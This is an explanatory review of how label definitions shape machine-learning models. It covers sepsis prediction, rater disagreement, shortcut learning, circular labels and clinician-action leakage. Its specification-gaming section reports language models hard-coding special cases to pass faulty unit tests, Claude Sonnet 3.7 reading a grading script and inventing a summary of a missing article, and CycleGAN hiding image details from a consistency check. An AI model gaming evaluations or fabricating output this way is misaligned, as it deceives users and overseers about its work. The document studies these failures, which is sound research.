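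Comparing published scores is a poor way to measure how a label's definition affects a model, because studies with different labels also had different patients and methods. Zhang, Kirchler and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, pooled results from 98 models in 36 studies. The average AUROC was 0.93 for studies that took their labels from diagnostic billing codes, compared with 0.87 overall. Sepsis-3 labels were associated with lower AUROC in one regression, but the association nearly disappeared in the final model, which adjusted for other features of the studies. Zhang and colleagues argue that the definitions are different prediction targets and that a lower score under Sepsis-3 may reflect a harder task. That is plausible, and the single-model comparison supports the general point.

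### Asking about facts and asking about rules

When people supply the labels, the wording of the question is part of the label's definition. A forum that bans obscene comments could ask raters whether each comment contains obscene language, and have a program record every "yes" as a violation. Logically, this should produce the same labels as asking raters whether the comment breaks the rule.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that it does not. They wrote four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on a forum. Each code prohibited three features. The pet code, for example, prohibited dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. The team collected 2,000 images or comments for each code, and 20 online workers labelled each item under each set of instructions.

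One group of raters, who did not see the rule, answered factual questions about whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if a rater said yes to any of them. Another group answered a normative question, or one about whether something is acceptable. These raters read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer.

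The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 37.8% of the meals, and to 63.3% of the meals on which the factual raters often disagreed with one another.

The method of counting violations could account for only part of this gap. If a rater wrongly marks each feature 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong mark among three is about 14%. But the factual group also marked the individual features more often, in 11 cases out of 12. The gap also remained when the researchers told another group of factual raters about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. In a smaller check, the order of the questions about features and violations made no significant difference.

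Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they apply a rule, because wrongly ruling that a dog breaks the pet code could harm its owner, while wrongly calling it large is only an inaccurate description. This is a hypothesis, since the experiment did not measure how raters weighed these consequences.

The team also trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items with normative labels. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50–95% of the data. For forum comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model improved it by only 2.1%.

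These results show that factual labels are a poor substitute if the goal is to reproduce people's rulings, but not that the rulings are right. Someone who wants strict enforcement could say that the normative raters were too lenient, and Balagopalan and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether judges should settle the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically. The gap may also differ in size on a real platform, because the researchers selected items in which a prohibited feature was arguably present and recruited all the raters through one website.

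### Turning several answers into one label

Raters who answer the same question often disagree, so designers need a rule for combining their answers. Suppose 12 of 20 factual raters say that a skirt is short, and 9 of 20 normative raters say that it breaks the dress code. Under a majority rule, the skirt is labeled a violation based on the factual answers but not the normative ones. If a quarter of the votes is enough, it is labeled a violation in both cases. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the gap between the two kinds of label persisted across a range of plausible thresholds.

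Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical model of where disagreement comes from. If rater i labels item j on occasion t, the answer depends on

μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

μⱼ is the item's true label, and βⱼ represents features of the item that make it hard for everyone. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" could mean that the bird can talk or that the cage can. ρᵢ is a lasting tendency of the rater, such as strictness or lack of expertise, and σᵢⱼₜ is a passing influence, such as tiredness. For yes/no labels, the sum is a position on an underlying scale, and a function then converts it into the probability that the rater answers correctly.

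Majority voting works well when raters make occasional, independent mistakes. If each rater is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three raters and 94.2% with five. But if an item is so misleading that each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, adding raters makes the wrong label more likely, and the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three raters and only 31.7% with five.

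Voting cancels out raters' individual tendencies only if those tendencies differ, and a panel of novices may share the same misunderstanding. Chew and colleagues recommend screening raters for expertise and holding practice rounds to align their standards, at least where the task has one right answer.

Instructions work differently, and the team did not include them in the models it fitted to data. Clearer guidelines can make an item less ambiguous and so reduce βⱼ. However, replacing a factual question with a normative one shifts the whole group's answers, as happened with the pet and meal codes. Voting cannot remove this shift, because every rater answered the same question.

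### Is disagreement error or information?

Researchers have long treated disagreement among raters as error. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, for instance, estimates each item's true label and each rater's reliability together. This approach makes sense for a question like whether a handwritten digit is a 7. Wrong labels also make models less accurate and tests misleading.

Other researchers, including Aroyo and Welty, Plank, and Davani and colleagues, argue that on subjects such as hate speech or sentiment there may be several defensible answers. Chew and colleagues express this by giving each rater a separate truth,

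μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ,

where δᵢⱼ is the rater's own stable reading of the item. Suppose 30% of potential raters find a comment insulting, the other 70% do not, and all of them would answer the same way next month. A majority vote in a large, representative panel records the comment as harmless, and the view of the 30% disappears from the data. A panel recruited mainly from that 30% would produce the opposite label. Those who want to keep disagreement would store the split itself, or train models to predict how different groups of raters would answer.

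One way to tell error from a difference in interpretation is to ask raters to reconsider their labels. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four raters judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same raters assessed whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it.

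The odds that a rater disagreed with the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on other items, but the odds that raters later rejected their own answers were about a third lower. This is consistent with raters interpreting the items differently rather than making mistakes. However, both figures partly result from how ambiguity was defined, because an item counted as ambiguous if the raters had accepted more than one label for it.

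Chew and colleagues also measured how much the second-round verdicts varied with the item, the person who wrote the label, the person judging it and the pairing of the two. They expected most of the variation to come from difficult items if everyone was aiming at one shared truth. If raters held different truths, more should come from the individual raters and from pairs who consistently accepted or rejected each other's reasoning. The estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for writers.

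The numbers seem to give only mixed support for the team's conclusion that individual truths describe this task better. Items account for nearly as much variation as judges, and a judge who rejects many explanations may simply be strict. The pairings are the most direct sign of shared interpretations, but they account for only about a tenth of the variation, and the data come from four people. Chew and colleagues warn that two raters can agree consistently because they learned the same rule of thumb or had the same training, so they treat the pattern as evidence for individual truths rather than proof.

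How to resolve the dispute depends partly on what the label is for. If a forum wants to know how many of its users a comment would insult, the split among representative raters is close to what it wants to measure, and a majority vote discards most of that information. A forum that wants to apply a written policy consistently needs one standard, and a rater who misread the policy is mistaken however firmly they hold their view.

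A forum that must make a single decision about each comment can still train its model on every rater's answer. The model then learns to predict the share of raters who would say yes, just as a model of hospital admissions learns their average rate. The forum can decide how large a share justifies removing a comment, and can change that threshold without collecting new labels. But careless answers distort the share, as a clerk's random errors distort recorded rates. Asking the same raters some questions again helps estimate how much of a split comes from such errors, though it can't detect a mistake that a rater makes every time.

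## What counts as specification gaming in a predictive model

The hospital algorithm trained on costs predicted them well but still passed over sick patients. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on the definition. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

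*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming by a language model as taking an action that scores highly on an evaluation function but that the model's developers or users did not intend.

The 2026 definition is about the action, whereas the 2020 definition is about the outcome. The difference matters when a surprising action turns out well. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which astonished human experts and proved pivotal. Nobody had intended that move, so the 2026 definition, read literally, would count it as gaming. "Unintended" therefore has to mean that the designers would reject the behaviour if they understood it, not just that they failed to foresee it. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped block on a single spectrum and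 accept that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart.

### Why a model can game without planning to

Both definitions come from research on agents, meaning systems that choose actions in an environment. A program that only estimates the chance of cancer or rearrest may seem a poor fit. The argument for including it has two premises:

1. Training selects models by their score on a criterion.
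2. Some criteria give an unintended behaviour a score at least as high as the intended one.

If both are true, training can produce the unintended behaviour even in a model that has no plans and no information about the criterion.

The first premise needs qualifying because the score alone does not determine the result. The training method and the model's structure also make some rules easier to learn than others. Neither reliably favours the rules the designers want, and they may favour unintended ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs through repeated mutation and selection, reports that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a similar tendency in medical algorithms, which use whatever signals give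 the best performance on the dataset.

The second premise holds for only some criteria, so it needs checking case by case. One anecdote in the collection concerns GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving variants and favouring those that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

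A predictor's "behaviour" can mean the whole rule that links its inputs to its outputs, so the term can apply to predictors as well as evolved programs, even if predictors take no actions. Designers care about this rule because they will use the model on cases they have not seen. If "behaviour" meant only the model's answers on the test, a classifier that got every answer right would have done nothing unintended, however it reached those answers. Researchers can also test the rule directly, by changing one feature of an input and seeing whether the output changes.

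The objection does rule out some kinds of gaming. In another anecdote, an evolved program deleted the files that held the target outputs, and the scoring function then gave every candidate a perfect score. A predictor that can only return a number cannot delete files.

Both definitions refer only to the intentions of people, although the word "gaming" also suggests intent in the system. The collection includes a case that looks like deception but can be explained without intent. Ofria studied digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and mutation had produced organisms that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Random mutation and the deletion of fast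 copiers are enough to produce this result.

A system's intent and knowledge still affect what designers should expect from it. If it has information about how someone will score its work, it can exploit a flaw that never arose in training. Otherwise it can only repeat behavior that selection has built into it.

A model that predicts a bad label perfectly has done what its designers asked, but this doesn't rule out specification gaming, because the robot arm also did what it was asked. Krakovna and colleagues note that the flipped block is a good sign to someone developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve the objective. To someone who wants the blocks stacked, it is a failure. Krakovna and colleagues blame that failure on the specification, not the algorithm, and add that a better algorithm can make matters worse by finding an intricate unintended solution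 that a weaker one would miss. Doing what was asked therefore shows who is responsible for the failure. It is a stronger argument against calling the result gaming when the designers wanted the behaviour they got.

### How gaming differs from other failures

Other failures can look like gaming. The table compares them by how well the model scores on the designers' own criterion.

| Failure | Score on held-out cases from the same source | Score in a new setting |
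|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Low | Low |
| Random label noise | Limited by the noise | Limited by the noise |
| Misdefined target | High | High, if the label has the same errors there |
| Shortcut learning | High | Low, if the pattern changes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | High | Low, if the learned goal and the intended one come apart |

Overfitting is not specification gaming when the criterion is performance on held-out cases, as it normally is, because a model that has fitted the peculiarities of its training cases does badly on held-out ones. It would count as gaming only if the criterion were training loss, and then every model that memorised its data would qualify. Random label noise does not count as gaming either, because it lowers scores without rewarding any particular wrong rule.

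A misdefined target is a fault in the criterion, while gaming is a behavior of the model. A misdefined target can lead to gaming, as it did with the Lego blocks, but a model trained on such a target can also behave exactly as its designers expected.

In goal misgeneralisation, the criterion is sound, but the system learns a goal that matches it only in the training settings. Suppose designers train a delivery robot in buildings where the reception desk is always beside the front door, and reward it only for parcels that reach the desk. The robot may learn to take parcels to the front door. In a building with an upstairs reception, it would then leave them in the wrong place and earn no reward, whereas the robot arm earns its reward by doing the wrong thing.

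*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small simulated worlds in which researchers can tell specification problems from robustness problems. Each world has a reward that the agent receives and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. A failure is a specification problem if the two differ and a robustness problem if they agree. A hospital can't easily sort a model's failures this way, because it has no record of patients' needs to use as the performance function.

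Shortcut learning is harder to classify. A model that relies on a shortcut when the labels are correct seems to have a robustness problem, but it also uses the shortcut to score well on data that the designers chose. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward, so by their definition badly chosen data are a flaw in the specification. Krakovna's list of examples, which Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) describes, includes a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs.

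It therefore helps to count the data as part of the criterion. A model can then use a shortcut that games one test but makes it fail another.

### Five hard cases

One can classify a difficult case by asking which criterion the model scored highly on, what behaviour earned the score, and whether the designers would have rejected that behaviour.

A model that perfectly predicts patients' medical spending next year does what the manufacturer of the hospital algorithm asked for. Its target is misdefined, but it isn't gaming that target. It would be gaming if the designers had expected illness to determine the scores and the model had instead relied on signs that a patient has trouble getting care.

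The skin-lesion classifier is a better candidate. According to *CAMEO* (2026), clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often beside malignant ones. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives a very rough count for one image collection: 13% of cancerous images and 5% of benign ones contained some kind of measure. If 20% of the lesions were cancerous, a lesion photographed with a ruler would have a 39% chance of being cancerous. A model that used only rulers would have an AUROC of just 0.54, because most images don't contain one. But a model that already examines the lesion can improve slightly by using the ruler too, provided the clinician's worry reflects something the photograph doesn't show, such as recent growth. The paper reports that the networks learned to exploit the rulers.

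Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested a commercial classifier on images of 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles. They digitally added six different scale bars and changed nothing else. Without a scale bar, the classifier wrongly flagged 13 of the benign moles. With four of the six scale bars, it flagged between 60 and all 107. The share of melanomas it caught did not change significantly.

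Because the lesions were the same, the scale bars must have caused the extra false alarms. The result fits a learned association between rulers and cancer, though the classifier could also have mistaken unfamiliar markings for part of the lesion. Only the learned association would be gaming, because behaviour counts as gaming only if it helped the model's score. *Interpretations are useful* reports a case where the association did help. That model gamed its test by using a shortcut when its designers wanted a diagnosis based on the lesion.

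*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a similar problem with the order of test items. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve simulated neural networks that could learn which items were safe to eat. Each item appeared several times, with a reward or punishment for eating it. The researchers changed which items were edible in every generation so that networks could not inherit the answers. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score well without identifying any item by doing the opposite of what its last reward suggested.

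Here the unintended solution can score higher than the intended one. Suppose four items appear five times each. A network that learns as intended has to guess the first time it meets each item, so on average it gets 18 of 20 right. A network that relies on alternation has to guess only once, and averages 19.5.

The fitness function correctly rewarded networks for eating food and avoiding poison. The flaw was in the order of the items, which the researchers fixed by randomising it. This is gaming if the specification includes the training environment. Unlike the delivery robot, the networks failed without being put in a new setting, because they didn't learn the items even during training, as the researchers had wanted them to. Krakovna's list also includes this case. In Hackaday's retelling, the model proved unreliable in the real world, but the original experiment was a simulation.

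CycleGAN shows that a model can game a criterion that uses no human labels. It trains two image translators together, for example F, which turns aerial photographs into maps, and G, which turns maps into photographs. Training rewards outputs that look like real maps or photographs. It also penalises any difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction G(F(x)), with a matching penalty for maps. This penalty is meant to make the map show what is in the photograph.

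Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained such a model on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, and found that the reconstructions contained details that were not visible in the map. In one example, a white roof with black dots became plain grey on the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. The first translator had encoded them in variations too faint to see, which the second could decode. Adding random noise of about 1% of the brightness range almost completely disrupted the reconstruction, as did saving the map as a compressed JPEG file. Smoother noise had little effect, which suggests that most of the information was in fine detail.

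The consistency check encourages such a code because many photographs fit the same map. If ten equally likely photographs do, a translator that uses only the visible map will recover the right one at most one time in ten. Each of four pixels can be left alone or made very slightly brighter, which gives 16 versions of the map, enough to distinguish all ten photographs. Chu and colleagues write that the model learns to "cheat" (their quotation marks), and their explanation doesn't require intent, since training adjusts both translators to reduce the same loss. This is gaming because the designers wanted the map's visible content to carry the information, and it happened while the model was being trained on the criterion it gamed.

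In the final case, the label is wrong and visible to the model. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave language models programming problems with several unit tests (automatic checks of a program's output) and made one test in each problem subtly incorrect. The models had three attempts and were shown the expected and actual outputs after each. By default, they could also stop without submitting code. Suppose the problem is to add two numbers, but the faulty test lists 6 as the correct output for 2 and 3. A program can pass every test only by returning the wrong answer for that input, perhaps with a line that handles it as a special case.

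One of the tests was faulty, so the researchers counted any program that passed every test as gaming. That could include programs that were wrong because of a misreading of the problem, so they also had a language model check the code for special cases. A special case written only to pass the faulty test is gaming if the user wants a correct program.

### Gaming in training and gaming in use

An ordinary classifier's rule stops changing when training ends. If a clinic later photographs every lesion beside a ruler, a classifier that relies on rulers will raise more false alarms, and its score will fall. Relying on rulers was specification gaming on the designers' test because it raised the score there, but in the clinic it is an ordinary error.

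A language model can also game a criterion it first encounters in use, because the task itself may reveal how its work will be scored. In one run by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The model read the grading script, which checked little more than the format of the answers, and then made up a summary of the missing article, without any change to its parameters during the task.

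Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues think that gaming in use often stems from gaming in training. They found more of it in models after reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards for its outputs. But they had no access to the training records of leading commercial models, so they could not tell how much came from exploits that training had rewarded. The remedy depends on where the gaming comes from, because designers can remove rulers from a set of photographs and retrain the classifier, but they can't correct in advance every faulty test that a language model's users will write.

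Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for gaming during reinforcement learning, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation. Below, the term means specification gaming by a model trained with reinforcement learning.

### A definition and its unclear cases

A model games a specification when it scores highly on a stated criterion partly through behaviour that its designers did not intend and would reject if they understood it. The criterion includes the data or environment that produces the score. A predictor's behaviour includes the rule that links its inputs to its outputs.

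This definition sets no minimum for how much of the score must come from the unwanted behaviour. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a skin-lesion network with a component that responds to scale bars. The network uses this component only slightly more for melanoma than for other diagnoses. If removing all scale bars from the images barely changed such a network's score, reporting the size of the change would be more informative than calling the whole model a case of gaming.

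Developers and users may also have different intentions. The developers of a cost predictor may intend it to predict cost, while a hospital buys it to find sick patients. The 2026 definition mentions both groups but doesn't specify whose intention counts. The model has a misdefined target if the developers' intention counts, but it could be a case of gaming if the hospital's does.

Instructions can be ambiguous too. A programmer who tells a model to make all the tests pass may want exactly that, even if one test looks wrong. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that their tasks may contain such ambiguities, but note that on most tasks, at least one model seldom gamed the specification. This suggests that models can infer the intended behaviour, though it does not prove that every other reading is unreasonable.

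Even the ruler could be a legitimate input for some purposes. It reflects a clinician's concern, which is useful if a hospital only wants to decide which photographs a specialist should examine first. But if the clinician wants a second opinion, a model that relies on the ruler partly repeats the clinician's own judgment.

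## Predicting the label from the wrong evidence

When Winkler and colleagues added scale bars to photographs of harmless moles, a commercial classifier raised many more false alarms. Patient records contain similar traces of clinicians' actions, such as which tests they ordered and what time they drew blood. The records also contain the measurements that designers use to compute many labels. A model can use either kind of evidence to predict its label well without learning to detect illness.

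### Why training does not favour the intended evidence

The loss function compares predictions with labels and has no term for how the model reaches a prediction. Suppose that in a hospital's training data, every patient with a high level of lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis, has an urgent note from a nurse, and no other patient has such a note. One model predicts sepsis from the lactate level and another predicts it from the note. Their predictions match for every training patient, so their losses are equal. Their predictions would differ for a patient with high lactate and no note, but the training data contain no such patient.

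Usually the two kinds of evidence overlap only partly, and a model then needs both to reach the lowest loss. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, work this out for cross-entropy loss. Write A for the inputs that record clinicians' actions, V for all the other inputs, and L* for the lowest average loss that any model can reach with a given set of inputs. Then

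L*(V) − L*(V, A) = I(Y; A | V).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which A reduces uncertainty about the label once V is known. If it equals δ, a model that ignores A has a loss at least δ above the minimum, so any model that gets closer than that must use A. The formula is the same whether A carries information about the patient's body or about the doctor's opinion.

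Gradient descent also tends to learn simple patterns first. Suppose a patient is ill when exactly one of two blood tests is abnormal, and each test is abnormal half the time, independently of the other. Neither test predicts the illness alone, but together they predict it perfectly. A nurse's note agrees with the label in 90% of cases. In a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the covariance between that input and the label. The covariance is 0.20 for the note and 0 for each test, so only the note's weight changes. A neural network can learn the combination of tests, but it must adjust several weights together, and meanwhile the note already predicts most of the labels.

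Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues, *The pitfalls of simplicity bias in neural networks*, in which theory and experiments showed networks favouring simpler features and sometimes ignoring complex ones that predicted better. Those results apply to particular kinds of data and training, so the tendency may not hold in every case.

### Labels computed from the model's own inputs

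A circular label is one that designers compute from the same measurements that the model receives. Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, found this problem in several well-known sepsis models. Two of them used labels for systemic inflammatory response syndrome, which a patient has if at least two of these four criteria hold:

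- a heart rate above 90 beats per minute
- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- more than 20 breaths per minute
- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microlitre

The designers also gave the models these four measurements as inputs.

If the label and the inputs come from the same moment, a model can reach an AUROC of 1.0 by counting the criteria each patient meets. Every positive case meets at least two and every negative case meets fewer, so the count ranks every pair correctly. Someone who has just run upstairs, with a heart rate of 110 and 24 breaths per minute, gets a positive label and a positive prediction. The perfect score shows that the model learned the rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule finds patients who are ill. Testing on held-out patients doesn't reveal the problem, because their labels come from the same rule.

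A model that predicts the label several hours ahead can't reproduce it exactly, but it still benefits from the overlap. Suppose 80% of patients who meet the criteria at 4 p.m. already met them at noon, compared with 5% of patients who don't. A program that reports only whether each patient meets the criteria at noon would have an AUROC of 0.875 for predicting the 4 p.m. label. Excluding patients who already meet the criteria removes this advantage, but a model can still single out a patient who meets one criterion and whose heart rate of 88 is just below the threshold for a second.

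Schamoni and colleagues compare the problem to checking the law of the lever with people on a seesaw. Testing whether the seesaw balances as the law predicts requires knowing the people's weights. Weighing them on a beam balance assumes the law is true, because a beam balance works by the same law. A spring scale avoids this circularity because it doesn't rely on the law of the lever.

The team used doctors' judgement to label sepsis. Every day for about a year, senior specialists at a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany, recorded on a tablet whether each patient had sepsis and how severe it was. They were told to rely on their expertise and not to apply the guidelines strictly. The study covered 620 patients, of whom 200 developed sepsis. It left out patients who already had sepsis when they arrived, since the unit had no earlier data from which to predict it.

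For 127 patients, a second specialist also filled in a short version of the form. Agreement on whether the patient had sepsis was 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team computed Sepsis-3 labels from the patients' records and compared them with the doctors' labels day by day. Agreement was only 0.34 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale. Krippendorff's alpha was very similar for this comparison, so the choice of scale does not explain the gap.

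The rule and the doctors often disagreed, but the gap doesn't show which was right. Specialists in one unit may share habits as well as expertise, and either would produce high agreement. They also saw many of the same vital signs and laboratory results that the model later received, so their labels are not fully independent of its inputs. But the doctors' labels don't follow a fixed formula that a model could recover in training.

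The team trained linear models and neural networks on 42 measurements from routine monitoring and laboratory tests, together with age, sex and common existing conditions. At 24 hours before sepsis began, the best linear model and the best network both had an AUROC of 0.670. Between 12 and 8 hours before onset, the network reached 0.817 and the linear model 0.808. Earlier studies with computed labels had reported about 0.83 for a similar interval, though their patients and outcomes differed. A label without the circularity therefore did not make prediction much worse, even with far fewer patients.

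The linear model trained on the new label also contradicts parts of the Sepsis-3 rule. The organ-failure score behind Sepsis-3 adds points for a low platelet count and for high creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The model instead predicted higher risk for high platelets and low creatinine. Schamoni and colleagues suggest biological reasons, such as platelets strengthening the inflammatory response before sepsis begins. A model trained on the computed label probably wouldn't have shown this pattern, because departing from the rule would have made it less accurate. But the inputs are correlated, so each weight depends on which other inputs the model has. The creatinine weight may partly reflect the fact that the model also uses the ratio of urea nitrogen to creatinine.

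Expert labels are scarce, as Schamoni, Hagmann and Riezler (2022) acknowledge in a later paper on sepsis. Designers who can't obtain them can train the model to predict an outcome that isn't among the inputs. Schamoni and colleagues cite a pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict death. Designers can also remove the label's defining measurements from the inputs, but a sepsis model without heart rate or temperature would lose some of the best evidence of illness.

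### Models that use clinicians' actions

Doctors order extra tests when something worries them, so an order can predict what happens to a patient regardless of the test result. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, cite earlier research in which patients with an abnormal white blood cell count were, on average, more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count from a sample taken at an unusual hour.

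An invented example shows how a test order becomes evidence. In a group of patients with identical vital signs, 10% have sepsis. Doctors suspect sepsis in 60% of the patients who have it and in 10% of those who don't. They order a lactate test for 90% of the patients they suspect and for 20% of the others. They therefore order the test for 62% of the patients with sepsis (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) and 27% of those without it. A model given only whether a doctor ordered the test has an AUROC of 0.675, without the test result or any difference in vital signs.

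Yang and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates is the product of two differences. The first is how much more often doctors suspect sepsis in patients who have it than in those who don't (0.6 − 0.1). The second is how much more often they order a test when they suspect sepsis than when they don't (0.9 − 0.2), which makes the gap here 0.35. If doctors ordered the test for everyone, the second difference would be zero and the order would carry no information.

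In this example, 20% of patients with an order have sepsis, so the model doubles its estimate when an order appears. But among patients whose doctors suspect sepsis, 40% have it. The order is an imperfect sign of the doctor's suspicion, and that doctor learns nothing new from the model's estimate. Yang and colleagues prove the general result, assuming that the order adds no information about the patient once the doctor's suspicion and the other inputs are known.

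Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues measured how well models can predict from such evidence. They used hospital charges for 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The charges show, for example, that a patient had two tests for heart damage, but not the results. They trained neural networks on each patient's demographic details, the information available at admission, and the charges from the first day. The table compares the networks' AUROC with published results for models that used full electronic records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

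| Outcome | Charges and admission data | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models that score about the same as the charges-based models may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model meant to guide individual decisions should score higher. The charges-based models had some disadvantages. For example, they had only half an hour of charges for a patient admitted at 11:30 p.m., whereas the full-record models had 24 hours of data.

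The comparison is weaker evidence about how the full-record models work. The two sets of models used data from different patients, and the full-record results came from two hospitals. Demographic and admission details, which need not reflect a doctor's suspicion, accounted for most of the charges-based models' performance. Two sources can contain much the same information, so good predictions from one source do not prove that a model given both relies on that source. The gap in predicting deaths is also larger than it looks, because an AUROC of 0.89 means ranking 11% of pairs wrongly, compared with 5% for 0.95.

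The team found that models trained on all admissions did worse on heart attack patients than models trained only on those patients. This fits the idea that the same order can reflect different concerns in different patients, though a specialised model may have other advantages.

A model that relies on test orders can also mislead a doctor. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. The model still reports a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why, and these could raise the model's estimate again.

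### How this differs from data leakage

Leakage occurs when training or testing uses information that would not be available when the model makes a real prediction. One form is using the test cases to choose input columns, as in the example from Baygin and colleagues. In patient records, the leaked information was often recorded after the time of the prediction, for instance when a model that predicts an illness on Monday receives a diagnosis code that the hospital assigned at discharge that Friday.

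The choice of prediction time can also leak information. *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction* (Sherman, Gurm and colleagues, 2018) tested this on about 50,000 intensive-care admissions. A model first trained and tested on data from 24 hours before each patient died or went home predicted death with an AUROC of 0.963. But using the hours before discharge made the task too easy, as it does in sepsis studies, and a hospital can't know in advance when the final 24 hours will begin.

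A model predicting low blood potassium scored 0.897 when the team timed its training and test examples by counting back from each potassium measurement. The same model scored 0.740 when the team tested it at regular intervals after admission, as a hospital would use it. A model trained on examples taken at regular intervals scored 0.829 on that second test. Counting back from the measurement had therefore inflated the first score and made the model worse.

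If a doctor orders a lactate test at 10:00 and the model runs at 10:15, the order is already in the record, so using it is not leakage. Designers can check for leakage by reconstructing exactly what the record contained at 10:15, but this check would not flag the order. To decide whether the model could have helped before the doctor became concerned, they have to ask why the doctor ordered the test, and then evaluate the model on predictions made before the order.

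### Epic's sepsis model before doctors act

Kamran and colleagues ran such a test on the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Yang and colleagues report that the model's AUROC was 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the evaluation excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. One possible reason is that this version used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection.

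The second version did much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They treated the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the sign that doctors had recognised sepsis, and used the time of that order as the cut-off. If no such order came before the patient met Sepsis-3, they used the Sepsis-3 time instead.

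| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before the earliest order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Using antibiotics, lactate or cultures alone as the cut-off changed the scores by at most 0.02. The first version did worse at the same four systems, both before Sepsis-3 and before the earliest order, so differences between hospitals do not explain the improvement.

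In this study, however, doctors saw alerts from the second version. Some alerts may have prompted the orders that followed, which would make the model appear to have detected sepsis before the doctors did. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem because the doctors in their study never saw the scores. When they kept only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, they found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event definition, and a small drop under SEP-1. Alerts that changed doctors' behaviour therefore can't be the only reason for the model's success before those orders.

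The result was different for lactate. Before the first lactate order, AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The model may have depended on lactate tests, or on the concern that prompted them, but that would not explain the rise in AUPRC.

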